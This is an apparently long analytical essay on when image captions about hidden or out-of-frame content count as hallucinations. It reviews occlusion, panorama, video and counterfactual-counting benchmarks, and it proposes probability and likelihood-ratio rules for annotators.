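The naming rule used by Zhu and colleagues shows that a shared prior is not always a fault. If the visible half of an animal shows that it is a dog, knowledge of dogs is a good guide to the rest. Philosophers such as Helton and Nanay, who give background knowledge a role in justifying completions, should accept this. The claim about black shoes also rests on background knowledge, but the generalisation is much weaker. Agreement does not measure that difference, because annotators can share a weak generalisation as easily as a strong one.

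Agreement is better evidence when the annotators started with different expectations. Before seeing the picture, one person might put the chance that the woman was holding a cup at 1%, and another at 20%. Once they see a raised cup with her forearm running behind it, both should be nearly certain. Someone from an office where everyone wears black shoes and someone from an office where most people wear brown would still disagree about the shoes after looking, because the picture gives neither much reason to change their mind. A project loses some of this evidence if it recruits all its annotators from one place or lets them discuss their answers first.

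Disagreement between annotators sets a minimum error rate. If every answer either contains a hallucination or doesn't, at least one of three annotators is wrong whenever they split. They split on about 44% of the random answers in SHEEP, so at least about 15% of the individual verdicts must have been wrong. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because unanimous annotators can all be wrong.

That calculation assumes that each answer has one correct verdict. Two annotators might both think "he is standing" is 80% likely and disagree only about whether 80% is enough. Looking more carefully would not resolve their disagreement, but an instruction setting a minimum probability could. Other disagreements come from differences in knowledge, as with the birdwatcher and the novice. A single agreement score combines these cases with simple oversights, so a low score for unseen content would not show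 that the claims were unsupported either.

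## Model tests in which the hidden content is known

Nobody can check whether annotators are right about the suited man's shoes, because the photograph stops at his waist. Researchers testing models can avoid this problem by hiding part of a complete picture. They know what they hid, so they can score a guess about it as true or false.

In the tests below, researchers put black boxes over photographs of neatly arranged objects, pasted new objects in front of old ones, showed models one section of a panorama, or stopped videos after an object had gone out of sight. In the scored parts, models counted objects or chose from a list of answers. The results therefore show how often a model is right when it has to guess, but not whether a caption should have included the guess.

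### Counting behind a black box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can count objects when a black box covers some of them. The objects form a regular pattern, such as a grid or a circle, and the instructions tell the model to assume that the pattern continues behind the box. In one photograph, cups stand in four rows and four columns, so the answer is 16. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reported three rows with five visible cups in each, added two hidden columns, and multiplied three by seven to get 21. A grid with four columns cannot have five visible cups in a row, so the model had misread the visible part of the picture.

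The question has a definite answer only because the cups form a pattern. A box covering part of a random pile of coins might hide many coins or none. Pothiraj and colleagues therefore took photographs in which people had already marked every object and kept only those with a clear pattern. They placed each box by hand so that enough of the pattern remained visible. The resulting 924 photographs have an average of 61 objects, about 14 of them behind the box. They also generated 1,250 simple pictures of dots or squares.

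They measured error as

error = 100 × average of |true count − given count| / (true count + given count)

Answering 21 when the correct answer is 16 gives an error of 5/37, or 13.5%. A response without a usable number counts as an error of 100%. The table shows the average errors, in per cent, that Pothiraj and colleagues report.

| | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Dots and squares, no box | Dots and squares, with box |
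|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Kimi-VL | 23.5 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23.8 | 30.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Average of the models | 22.0 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| People | not reported | 3.8 | not reported | 0.9 |

The figures for people come from three students, who saw 100 pictures of each kind with the box in place. Their average error on the photographs was slightly worse than answering 17 when the correct answer is 16.

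Every model did worse with the box, but most of the error was present without it. The box added only 1.4 points to GPT-4o's error on photographs. When the researchers gave models the positions of the visible objects as text, so that they didn't have to find them in the picture, GPT-4o's error fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. When the text also included the positions of the hidden objects, its error fell to 2.9%. GPT-4o was therefore poor both at finding the visible objects and at working out how many were hidden. When it had to count only the hidden objects, its error was 26.1%, and the average for four models was 57.9%.

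CountGD, a program that is trained to count visible objects and ignores hidden ones, did better than all the vision-language models. On 149 photographs that were not in its training data, it had an error of 10.3% with the box in place. Giving the models CountGD's count of the visible objects helped, but their totals were still less accurate than CountGD's own. On average, leaving out the hidden objects gave a more accurate total than adding the models' guesses about them.

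Some guesses seem to have come from habit. GPT-4o too often answered with common group sizes, such as 8, 9, 10 and 12. In one picture, a box covers part of a circle of 11 dots. GPT-4o counted eight visible dots and answered 12, although nothing about a circle makes 12 dots more likely than 11.

These models are now old, and newer ones are much better at ordinary counting. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that strong vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting programs if they first locate each object. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like misreading the rows of cups. But Roboflow's benchmark doesn't test hidden objects, so its scores don't show how much better models have become at continuing a pattern behind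 a box.

### Hiding part of an object

Captions more often concern the hidden part of a single object than the missing members of a pattern. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, built a test of this kind, O-Bench. They started with photographs of unobstructed objects. GPT-4o suggested another object that could plausibly appear in each scene, an image generator produced it on a transparent background, and the researchers pasted it into the photograph. Since the rest of the photograph stayed the same, the original showed exactly what the new object covered.

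The process produced 40,000 pictures, and the researchers kept 1,365 after checking them by hand. They removed pictures that looked unnatural or hid so much of the object that nobody could recognise it. They had also excluded objects cut off by the edge of the photograph, so the test includes no cases like the suited man.

O-Bench has 4,588 multiple-choice questions divided among five tasks. The researchers tested 22 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. The figures for people come from three volunteers, who each answered 500 questions. All scores in the table are percentages of correct answers.

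| Task | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one named object partly hides another | 50.0 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Say whether a named object is partly hidden | 50.0 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Choose the correct description of the whole object | 25.0 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
| Answer a question that depends on the whole object and its surroundings | 25.0 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| Estimate what share of the object is hidden | 25.0 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
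| Average | 35.0 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

For the first two tasks, the researchers used the outlines of the objects to generate the questions and answers and calculate the hidden share automatically. People wrote the other questions, such as how many tyres a truck has (the correct answer is 12).

Choosing a description is the task most like judging a caption. The wrong descriptions differ from the correct one mainly in how they describe the hidden part. For a sign with a wheelchair symbol, the options differ on whether the wheel is a circle or a semicircle and whether the seated figure is angular or rounded. The pasted object covers 44% of the sign, and only one of the 22 models chose correctly. Across all models, accuracy on this task was 57.3% when the pasted object hid less than a fifth of the object behind it and 36.8% when it hid at least two fifths.

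People's score of 91.3% is good evidence that pictures often support detailed claims about hidden parts. An annotator who rejected every such claim would reject many that people can get right. But the people in the test saw four descriptions and knew that one was correct. An annotator who reads a single caption about the sign has no such guarantee and must consider every shape the wheel might have.

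Many models also failed to detect that anything was hidden. On the second task, several scored no better than chance, usually because they answered that a partly hidden object was in full view. Liu and colleagues call this an overly conservative bias, but a captioner with this bias could still make false claims. For example, it might treat the visible half of a wheel as the whole object and describe it as a semicircle.

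Writing out their reasoning before answering raised the average scores of three models by about five points. The published results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The human scores and the effect of hiding more of an object are less likely to become outdated.

O-Bench always leaves part of the object visible. *SceneFunRI* (2026), which is about finding objects completely out of view, notes that most earlier tests share this limit. These tests are relevant to the woman's hidden hand, because her forearm is visible, but not to any drink in her cup.

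### Beyond the edge of the picture

A panoramic photograph covers the view in every direction, so a researcher can crop an ordinary-looking picture from it and still know what lies beyond each edge. *OpenView* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses panoramas to test what models infer about content outside the frame.

Their benchmark has 1,155 questions based on 77 panoramas, seven from each of 11 kinds of place, such as homes, farms and stations. About half of the questions ask what is likely to be beyond the visible area. The rest ask what the camera would show if someone turned or tilted it, so the model has to work out where something is as well as what it is. Each question has five options, and the last combines or rejects the others, as in "None of the above". The model cannot choose an option saying that the picture does not show enough to tell.

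A model proposed the pictures, questions, answers and reasons. Five volunteers then checked them over several rounds, with the full panorama on the screen. They spent four to five minutes on each question, rewrote poor ones and removed any that were trivial or relied on invented content. The researchers also tried replacing the picture with written descriptions of the objects in it. About a quarter of the questions could still be answered correctly, so the researchers sent these back for revision to make the answers depend more on the layout of the scene.

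Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a picture could usually have several different surroundings. Some wrong options contradict the panorama, while others are only less plausible given what is visible. A high score therefore shows that a model can compare possibilities well, but doesn't show that it can determine what is outside the frame.

Ten other volunteers answered 11 questions each and got 86.0% right. With only 110 answers, that figure could easily be off by several points. Volunteers who answered the same question usually agreed (kappa was 0.82). The table gives the volunteers' score and some of the models' scores, in per cent.

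| | Correct answer | Good reasons, among correct answers | Correct answer with good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.9 | 97.9 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.0 | 93.4 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3 | 93.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on OpenView | 67.2 | 91.6 | 61.6 |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was the newest model in the test and did best when both the answer and the reasons had to be right. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct answer more often than any other untrained model in the table, but its reasons were inadequate for a quarter of its correct answers. When both had to be right, it was well behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.

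Scoring the reasons separately matters because a model that guesses at random among five options will be right 20% of the time. Annotators have to judge whether the visible evidence supports the claim, and a score for reasons comes closer to measuring that.

The scores for reasons are less certain than the scores for answers because another model, GPT-5 mini, judged them. It compared each model's reasons with ones that people had revised. On 150 responses, its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.42 because most responses were good and chance agreement was high. A stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Nobody scored the volunteers' reasons, so their 86.0% may also include some lucky guesses.

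Models could answer many questions from written descriptions of the visible objects alone. GPT-5 scored 54.2% this way, against 64.0% with the picture. If the descriptions mention a sink and a cooker, for example, a model can make some guesses about the rest of the room. The descriptions came from the picture, so this is a weaker control than showing a model a blank image.

Models had particular trouble with questions about turning the camera. GPT-5.4 got only 59.3% of these right, compared with 70.5% of the questions about likely surroundings. People did slightly better on the camera-turning questions (89.6%) than on those about surroundings (83.0%), but the difference is uncertain because there were few answers.

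Chen and colleagues also examined the errors of six models. About 70% were reasoning errors, and the rest came from missing or inventing something in view. One reasoning error was treating an object's absence from the picture as evidence that it was unlikely to be nearby. Annotators could make the same mistake, for example by concluding that a man is barefoot because the photograph ends at his waist and shows no shoes.

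### Training models to guess better

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the models. They used the large model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write more than 158,000 questions about some 16,000 other panoramas, with reasons for and against each option. The model also gave each question a confidence rating, and the researchers kept only those with the highest rating. They then trained four smaller models on these.

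The average share of correct answers rose from 48.3% to 62.3%. LLaVA-NeXT, the oldest and weakest model, rose from 35.6% to 60.6% and accounts for nearly half of the total improvement, while InternVL3.5 rose only from 51.2% to 57.1%. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, chose the correct answer slightly more often than GPT-5.4.

Three people checked 110 of the training questions, and 71.8% passed. Another 5.5% had a wrong answer, 8.2% were ambiguous, and the rest had weak wrong options or flawed reasons. The models still improved, which suggests that such training does not need perfect data. They are unlikely to have learned only to repeat these errors, because people had checked the separate benchmark.

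Part of the improvement from training may come from learning how to approach the questions. The researchers told some models, without training them, to describe the visible scene, infer what was likely to lie in each direction, and only then compare the options. For InternVL3.5, this raised the share of correct answers with good reasons from 43.7% to 51.3%, compared with 51.4% after training. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the instructions produced about two thirds of the gain from training, while LLaVA-NeXT did not benefit from them.

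Training also changed how a model described unseen surroundings. Chen and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B a picture and had it describe what the camera would see after each of seven turns to the right. An image generator then used the descriptions to extend the picture into a panorama. Before training, the model often repeated objects from the original picture, but afterwards it introduced plausible new ones.

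Descriptions of new objects are useful for extending a picture, but most of them would be hallucinations in a caption of the original. The benchmark scores do not show whether the trained models also began to mention unseen objects in ordinary captions. A developer who trained a captioner this way would need to test for that separately.

### Objects last seen in an earlier frame

In a video, an object that is now out of sight may have been visible a few seconds earlier. Ma, Ban and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use this kind of evidence in *Long Time No See*. Their benchmark, BEYOND3D, appeared in September 2026 and uses videos that people recorded with head-mounted cameras while cooking. Existing annotations of these videos record when someone moved an object, such as a box of eggs, and where they put it.

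The researchers combined these records with the camera's position and a 3D model of each kitchen to work out when an object was visible. They then selected 1,000 moments when an object that someone had moved was out of sight, usually because the camera had turned away, and inspected each one by hand. Each moment has eight questions, which cover whether the object is visible, when it was last visible, when someone last put it down, which fixture it is nearest to, and its distance and direction from the camera and from another object. Another 1,000 questions are about visible objects, so a model cannot succeed by always answering that the object is not visible.

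Ma and colleagues tested nine openly available models. The best, Qwen-3.6-27B, averaged 42.2%, compared with 29.7% expected from random guessing. They do not report scores for people or for the strongest commercial models, so their results don't show how far current models in general are from human performance.

Its most useful result for captioning comes from comparing models' answers when they had the question text alone, the final frame, or the whole video up to that point. The table gives, in per cent, the nine models' average accuracy on two of the questions and the overall average for Qwen-3.6-27B.

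| | Question only | Final frame | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fixture is the object nearest to? | 31.2 | 25.5 | 45.6 |
| Is the object visible now? | 50.2 | 70.0 | 59.6 |
| All questions, Qwen-3.6-27B | 31.7 | 35.2 | 42.2 |

The video helps with the first question because it shows where the person put the object. The final frame alone does not, and models did slightly worse with it than with no picture, perhaps because they tended to pick fixtures that were in view. The final frame is enough to tell whether the object is visible now, and the extra frames seem to have distracted the models.

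Models named the nearest fixture correctly more often than the 22.7% expected by chance, even without a picture. Ma and colleagues attribute this to ordinary associations, such as milk cartons with fridges. Suppose the caption of a cooking video ends with "the milk is in the fridge". If an earlier frame showed the person putting it there, the claim is well supported, even though the fridge door is now closed. If the model wrote it only because milk is usually kept in fridges, the claim may be just as true, but it isn't based on the video. An annotator who saw only the final frame could not tell these cases apart, so anyone labelling video captions needs to see the same frames the model was given.

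Models were also less accurate the longer the object had been out of sight. Average accuracy was 40.4% after 2 to 10 seconds, 34.8% after 11 to 30 seconds, and 31.9% after more than 30 seconds, which is close to chance. The object's location is no less certain after a minute, because the annotations would record any further move, so the models were failing to find or keep track of evidence that was still there in earlier frames.

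Telling Qwen-3.6-27B when the person had moved the object improved its answers to later questions, but some were still wrong. In one case, the model correctly inferred that someone had left the lid of a food processor on the counter, but incorrectly located it in front of the camera instead of behind. A caption based on this answer would have been wrong if it gave the lid's direction, even though "on the counter" was correct.

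### From a forced guess to a caption

The share of GPT-5.4's caption claims about unseen content that are true could be higher or lower than its 64.9% score on OpenView. A captioner can leave out anything it is unsure of, so if GPT-5.4 mentioned only its safest inferences, far more than 64.9% of them might be true. But a caption also comes without a list of options, so the model can't gain from lucky guesses among them as it can on the test. If GPT-5.4 guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it knew the answer to about 56% of the questions, because (0.649 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.56.

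Leaving out doubtful claims works only if the model can tell which ones are doubtful. An overconfident captioner would include some of its worst guesses. Pothiraj and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL was generally less confident when its counts were further off, but it was sometimes very confident in a bad count when a box hid some of the objects. *Object Counting Across Modalities* also cites research in which models were consistently overconfident in their counts.

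The researchers also chose hidden content that people could reasonably infer. Pothiraj and colleagues excluded photographs without a pattern, and Liu and colleagues excluded objects too well hidden to recognise. Nobody makes a similar selection before a model writes a caption. People's low error on what the black box covered is therefore no reason to trust their guesses about the contents of a closed box or a man's unseen shoes.

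Some questions supply an assumption that a caption would have to justify. Under the counting instructions, the model is to assume that the pattern continues, and in several BEYOND3D questions, that the object is still where someone left it. A model that answers "16 cups" is only working out what follows from the assumption, while a caption that mentions 16 cups also asserts that the grid has no gap behind the box. That is reasonable to believe of a neat grid, but an annotator has to decide whether it is reasonable for each picture.

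A score based on truth would also count the well-supported claim "she is holding a cup" as an error in the rare picture where the cup hung from a wire. Such cases matter less when the score covers many pictures. If 98 out of 100 women photographed in that position were holding the cup, the claim would still be a reliable inference.

Researchers could apply the same method to captions. They could crop full-length photographs of men in suits at the waist and have a model caption the cropped images without asking it what is missing. They could then check the originals to see how many of the men described as standing were standing, and how many of the shoes described as black were black. They would also have to count how often the captions made such claims, since a model could get a perfect score by making only safe ones, such as that the men had legs.

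## Tests that separate the image's contribution from background expectation

A model that wrote only that men in suits have legs would nearly always be right, but it could write the same thing without seeing the photographs. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, separates what a picture contributes from what people would expect anyway:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

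The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the picture, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the visible evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose 5% of women in photographs are holding a cup, so the prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Suppose a forearm runs behind a raised cup in 2% of photographs of women who are holding one, but in only 0.01% of photographs of women who are not. The likelihood ratio is then 2/0.01 = 200. In a photograph with this arrangement, the posterior odds that the woman is holding a cup are about 10.5, a probability of 10.5/11.5, or about 0.91.

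| Claim | Probability before looking | Likelihood ratio | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She is holding a cup" | 0.05 | 200 | 0.91 |
| "He wears black shoes" | 0.30 | 2 | 0.46 |
| "He has two legs" | 0.998 | about 1 | 0.998 |

The ratio for the shoes is 2 on the assumption that suits are twice as common among men in black shoes as among other men. The ratio for the legs is about 1 because a photograph cropped at the waist looks much the same however many legs the man has.

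The claims about the cup and the legs are both probable, but only the claim about the cup is probable because of the photograph.

### Two rules for accepting a claim

A project could set a minimum for the final probability or for the likelihood ratio. With a minimum probability of 0.9, annotators would accept the cup and the legs but reject the black shoes. With a minimum likelihood ratio of 10, they would accept only the cup.

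Readers want captions to be true, which supports the probability rule. A claim that is right 998 times in 1,000 will rarely mislead anyone, whether its probability comes from the image or from background knowledge. Such knowledge can be a good reason for a belief, as it is for what we believe about the hidden middle of Chudnoff's dog. A strict ratio rule would make annotators reject "the cup has a back", because nearly all cups have backs and the photograph adds nothing to that expectation.

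One argument for the ratio rule is that a hallucination label should record whether the image supports the claim. Under the probability rule, annotators would accept safe statements that apply to almost any picture, such as "the man has a liver", so a model could fill its captions with them. Annotators would also accept the claim that the lottery ticket will not win the jackpot. The ratio rule excludes these claims. It also depends less on annotators sharing the same expectations. Someone who thinks 80% of men wear black shoes would put the suited man's chance of wearing them at 0.89, while someone who starts from 30% would put it at 0.46, but both could agree that the suit only doubles the odds.

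But a high ratio doesn't make a claim probable. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in surgical scrubs and the caption calls her a neurosurgeon. If one woman in 10,000 is a neurosurgeon and scrubs are 100 times more common in photographs of neurosurgeons, the caption passes a minimum ratio of 10 but has only about a 1% chance of being true. So the ratio rule also needs a minimum probability.

The ratio also depends on what the annotator takes for granted. If the annotator has already accepted from the photograph that there is a man, the photograph adds nothing about his legs. But if the claim is "there is a man with two legs here", the photograph is strong evidence for it, because most photographs do not show men. Annotators would need instructions on which parts of a sentence to treat as settled before judging the rest.

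The ratio rule resembles the sensitivity rule that Helton and Nanay reject, but it is more lenient. The claim about the cup fails the sensitivity rule because of one possibility, the advertiser's wire. The likelihood ratio counts all the situations in which the woman is not holding a cup, weighted by how common they are, and the photograph would look different in nearly all of them.

### Taking the picture away

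Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for most captions, but researchers can test whether a model needs a picture by asking it the same question without the picture.

Watahiki and colleagues included this control in VACT, their test of sentences about hidden content. VACT has 122 questions, each with a correct sentence and a wrong one. In half, the wrong sentence describes a false completion, such as a drinking straw whose hidden end is shaped like a spoon. In the other half, it denies a completion, for instance by saying the straw does not appear to continue all the way into the glass.

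The researchers gave five models each question twice, once with its picture and once with a blank image. The instructions were the same both times and told the model that it would see an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Japanese, picture | Japanese, blank | English, picture | English, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 77 | 88 | 80 |
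| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 60 | 56 | 90 | 78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 67 | 54 | 79 | 62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 56 | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| People | 94 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With Japanese prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 9 mistakes with the pictures and 11 without them. GPT-4o made 13 with the pictures and 28 without, though its accuracy without them was still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

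Given a choice between a glass whose back is shaped much like its front and a straw that ends in a spoon, most people would choose correctly without seeing the picture, and a model could do the same. Watahiki and colleagues suggest that training text more often affirms completions than denies them, which would make models less likely to choose denials. This fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose only three denials when the image was blank, but not GPT-4o, which wrongly chose a denial in 21 of 61 questions and a false completion in only 7.

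A high score with blank images shows that a correct answer to these questions is poor evidence that a model used the picture, but the model may still use pictures when it has them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have used the photograph of the glass and reached the same answer it would have given without it.

The picture helped more with hidden colours than with hidden parts of objects. On 36 questions involving colour, GPT-4o's accuracy in Japanese rose from 64% with blank images to 86% with the pictures. On 38 questions about parts of objects, it rose only from 74% to 77%. One plausible reason is that the hidden side of an object is often the same colour as the visible side, and a model needs the picture to identify that colour. This doesn't apply to the suited man's shoes, because no part of them is visible.

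Some models did worse on certain kinds of question when they had the picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83% on colour with the pictures and 89% without them, a difference of only two questions. Watahiki and colleagues suspect a linguistic cause. Every correct Japanese sentence uses the verb *mieru*, which literally means "can be seen" but in this construction marks a conclusion drawn from visual evidence. A model that takes the verb literally may reject a correct sentence because the part in question cannot be seen. The researchers have not tested this directly, but language clearly matters. With the pictures, LLaVA-NeXT-110B scored 30 points lower in Japanese than in English, whereas replacing the pictures with blanks lowered its English score by only 12 points.

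### How VACT's answers became correct

In most tests with artificially hidden objects, researchers knew what they had covered, but in VACT nobody looked behind the glass. The researchers wrote each pair of sentences so that people could easily identify one as correct, then collected 101 responses online to check. They split the questions into two sets so that no participant saw both versions of a question, and dropped any question that fewer than half of respondents answered as intended.

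People guessing at random would also score half, so the check removed only questions where most people disagreed with the researchers. If the researchers and most respondents shared a mistaken expectation, the question would stay in the test with the wrong answer marked as correct. Some of the pictures are drawings, and the drawn die, for example, has no far side to check.

VACT therefore measures whether models prefer the descriptions that people find natural. That is useful for a system that has to understand how people talk about what they see, but it doesn't establish how often those descriptions are true. The human score of 94% doesn't establish this either, and the researchers calculated it after dropping the questions on which people did worst.

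People did not answer the questions with blank images either. They might have scored almost as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or much worse, so VACT cannot show how much the pictures contributed to human judgements. A labelling project could test this by showing some annotators only the caption and asking which claims were probably true. If they accepted "he has two legs" as often as annotators who also saw the picture, that agreement would be little evidence of what the photograph showed.

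### Whole benchmarks without pictures

VACT is small and its models are old, but newer models also do well without images on larger tests. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. OpenView's text-only control gave a similar result for content outside the frame.

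These percentages overstate the models' knowledge because they include lucky guesses. On one benchmark of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, a model that scored 75% with the scans and guessed at random without them would still keep two thirds of its accuracy. But guessing cannot explain all the results. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with images, GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without the images and 76% with them. Asadi and colleagues describe these as four-option questions, so guessing would give 25%.

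The wording of the prompt in a no-image test also affects the result. GPT-5.1 generally did better when researchers asked the question as though an image were attached than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A control that tells the model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions about images and put them to models without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details, such as the characters on a car's number plate, more than 60% of the time. Nothing in these descriptions showed that the images were missing. A description can sound as though it came from a picture when it came entirely from the question and the model's general knowledge, so an annotator cannot tell from a caption's tone or level of detail whether the image supports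 it.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to each question with and without its image. It labels some of the responses given with the image "mirage-like", but treats this label as an indirect sign, since the output alone cannot show whether the model used the image. Captions raise the same difficulty, because a model might write "he has two legs" with or without the photograph.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any model under test answers correctly without the image. This is close to applying a ratio rule to test questions, because it removes those that models can answer from background knowledge. Doing this with three models left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

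The method is wasteful because it also discards questions that need the picture. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of those questions, which would then be discarded.

Cleaning also leaves a biased selection of questions. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, worse than random guessing. This can happen because the cleaned set contains only questions the model got wrong without the image, so whenever it gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. The low score suggests that the images often failed to change GPT-5.1's answers, but it is not a fair measure of how well the model reads microscope images in general.

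### Cats with three legs

When background expectation and the picture agree, a correct answer could come from either. Pictures of atypical objects separate the two, because the expected answer is wrong for those pictures.

Frank and Allaway (2025), in *VISaGE*, collected 1,601 photographs of exceptions to common generalisations, such as three-legged cats, lionesses without manes and toy alligators without scales. They matched these with the same number of typical photographs and checked them by hand. Eleven fairly small, openly available models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Does this cat have 4 legs?"

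On average, the models answered 79% of these questions correctly for typical photographs and 71% for exceptions. For the other 29% or so of exceptions, they in effect attributed the usual feature to the animal or object. This error rate ranged from 16% to 47%. These figures cover all kinds of features, and Frank and Allaway do not report leg counts separately.

The averages combine two different patterns. LLaVA-NeXT was right about 91% of typical photographs but only 53% of exceptions, as one would expect from a model that relies heavily on what is usual. Four other models did better on the exceptions, but not necessarily because they made more use of the picture. The correct answer was always "yes" for typical photographs and "no" for exceptions, so a model that tended to answer "no" would do well on the exceptions without using the picture. Frank and Allaway suggest another possibility,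 that the question itself is a clue that something is unusual. People rarely ask whether a cat has four legs unless there is some doubt.

The same models that gave pictures too little weight on some questions also let them influence answers that should not have depended on them. When the question was about cats in general, average accuracy was 82% with a photograph of a typical cat but only 39% with a photograph of an atypical one. For example, models shown a three-legged cat often denied that cats have four legs.

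### Extra parts and missing parts

Counting questions measure more clearly how often models fall back on the usual number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Five leading models of the time averaged 2.1% accuracy on these pictures, although they had counted perfectly in a check with unaltered pictures of familiar subjects. Across all seven kinds of picture, which also included altered flags, logos and chessboards, the models gave the expected but wrong answer 75.7% of the time.

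The models' image-processing parts seem to have detected the extra legs. Vo and colleagues report that a simple classifier using the output of such parts could solve the leg task with 95% accuracy. They suspect that the language part of a model overrides this information. Removing the background raised average accuracy across the seven tasks from 17% to 38%, so the familiar setting may also make the usual answer more likely.

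Newer models do better but still have the problem. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one of each pair showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with extended reasoning off. The table gives average results for multiple-choice questions, in per cent.

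| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual number of parts | 91.6 | 98.9 |
| Correct, altered number of parts | 49.5 | 97.5 |
| Usual number given for an altered picture | 39.1 | not reported |
| Another wrong number given for an altered picture | 11.4 | not reported |

The figures for people come from majority votes among 25 annotators, who saw each picture for only a few seconds. Individual annotators would have made more mistakes, but people evidently have little trouble noticing an unusual number of ears when the ears are clearly visible.

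Models wrongly gave the usual number for 22% to 36% of the pictures in which the researchers had added parts, and for 64% to 67% of those in which they had removed parts, such as a picture of an animal with three legs instead of four. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. A missing leg also looks rather like a hidden one, and hidden legs are much more common in photographs. But the researchers had checked that the altered region was fully visible, so expecting a hidden leg led the models to the wrong answer.

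By Bayes' rule, the pictures should have outweighed the prior. Suppose 99% of cats have four legs, and a photograph that clearly shows only three is 1,000 times more probable if the cat has three legs than if it has four. Seeing the photograph should then lower the probability that the cat has four legs from 0.99 to about 0.09. A model that still answers "four" has given the picture far too little weight.

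Alzahrani and colleagues raised average accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points by telling models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped by the same amount, presumably because it made the animal or object harder to recognise. Switching on extended reasoning in four models raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Replacing a specific name in the question with a general one, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the models were probably recognising the subject from the image.

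An annotator can catch these errors by counting, because the parts are visible. The errors matter for hidden parts because they show how strong a model's expectations can be. If a model often gives a cat four legs when the photograph shows three, the same count for a cat behind a sofa is not evidence that the model based it on anything in the photograph.

### Objects that suit the scene

Models can also add whole objects to their descriptions of hidden regions. In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, Yun and Yang (2026) built a system that draws the hidden parts of objects in photographs. When much of an object is hidden, GPT-4o estimates the object's full extent and writes a short description of the hidden part. An image generator then uses the estimate and the description to complete the object.

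Yun and Yang report that GPT-4o sometimes mentioned related objects that were not in the image, even though its instructions were to describe only the target object, without the background or whatever was in front of it. In one case it described a woman as "holding a microphone", and in another it added sliced fruit. They attribute this to co-occurrence bias, a tendency to mention things that often appear together, but do not report how often it happened.

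The microphone shows how a claim about a hidden hand can go wrong. The raised cup is visible, but the microphone appears nowhere in the picture, and only the type of scene supports it. The instructions asked GPT-4o to speculate, so this example doesn't show how often it would invent a microphone in an ordinary caption.

The system worked well overall, but GPT-4o's estimates of the size of the hidden part helped it much more than its descriptions of what was hidden. On one collection of photographs, the size estimates raised the overlap between the completed objects and outlines drawn by people from 74.8% to 85.6%. Adding the descriptions left it at 85.6%. Overlap doesn't measure colour or texture, but when another program had to recognise the completed objects, the descriptions raised its accuracy by only half a point to one point.

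### People with limb differences

"He has two legs" has so far served as the safe claim about the man cropped at the waist, but it is false for some people. Because some people have limb differences, from birth or from amputation, the usual assumption about the unseen part of a body can be wrong.

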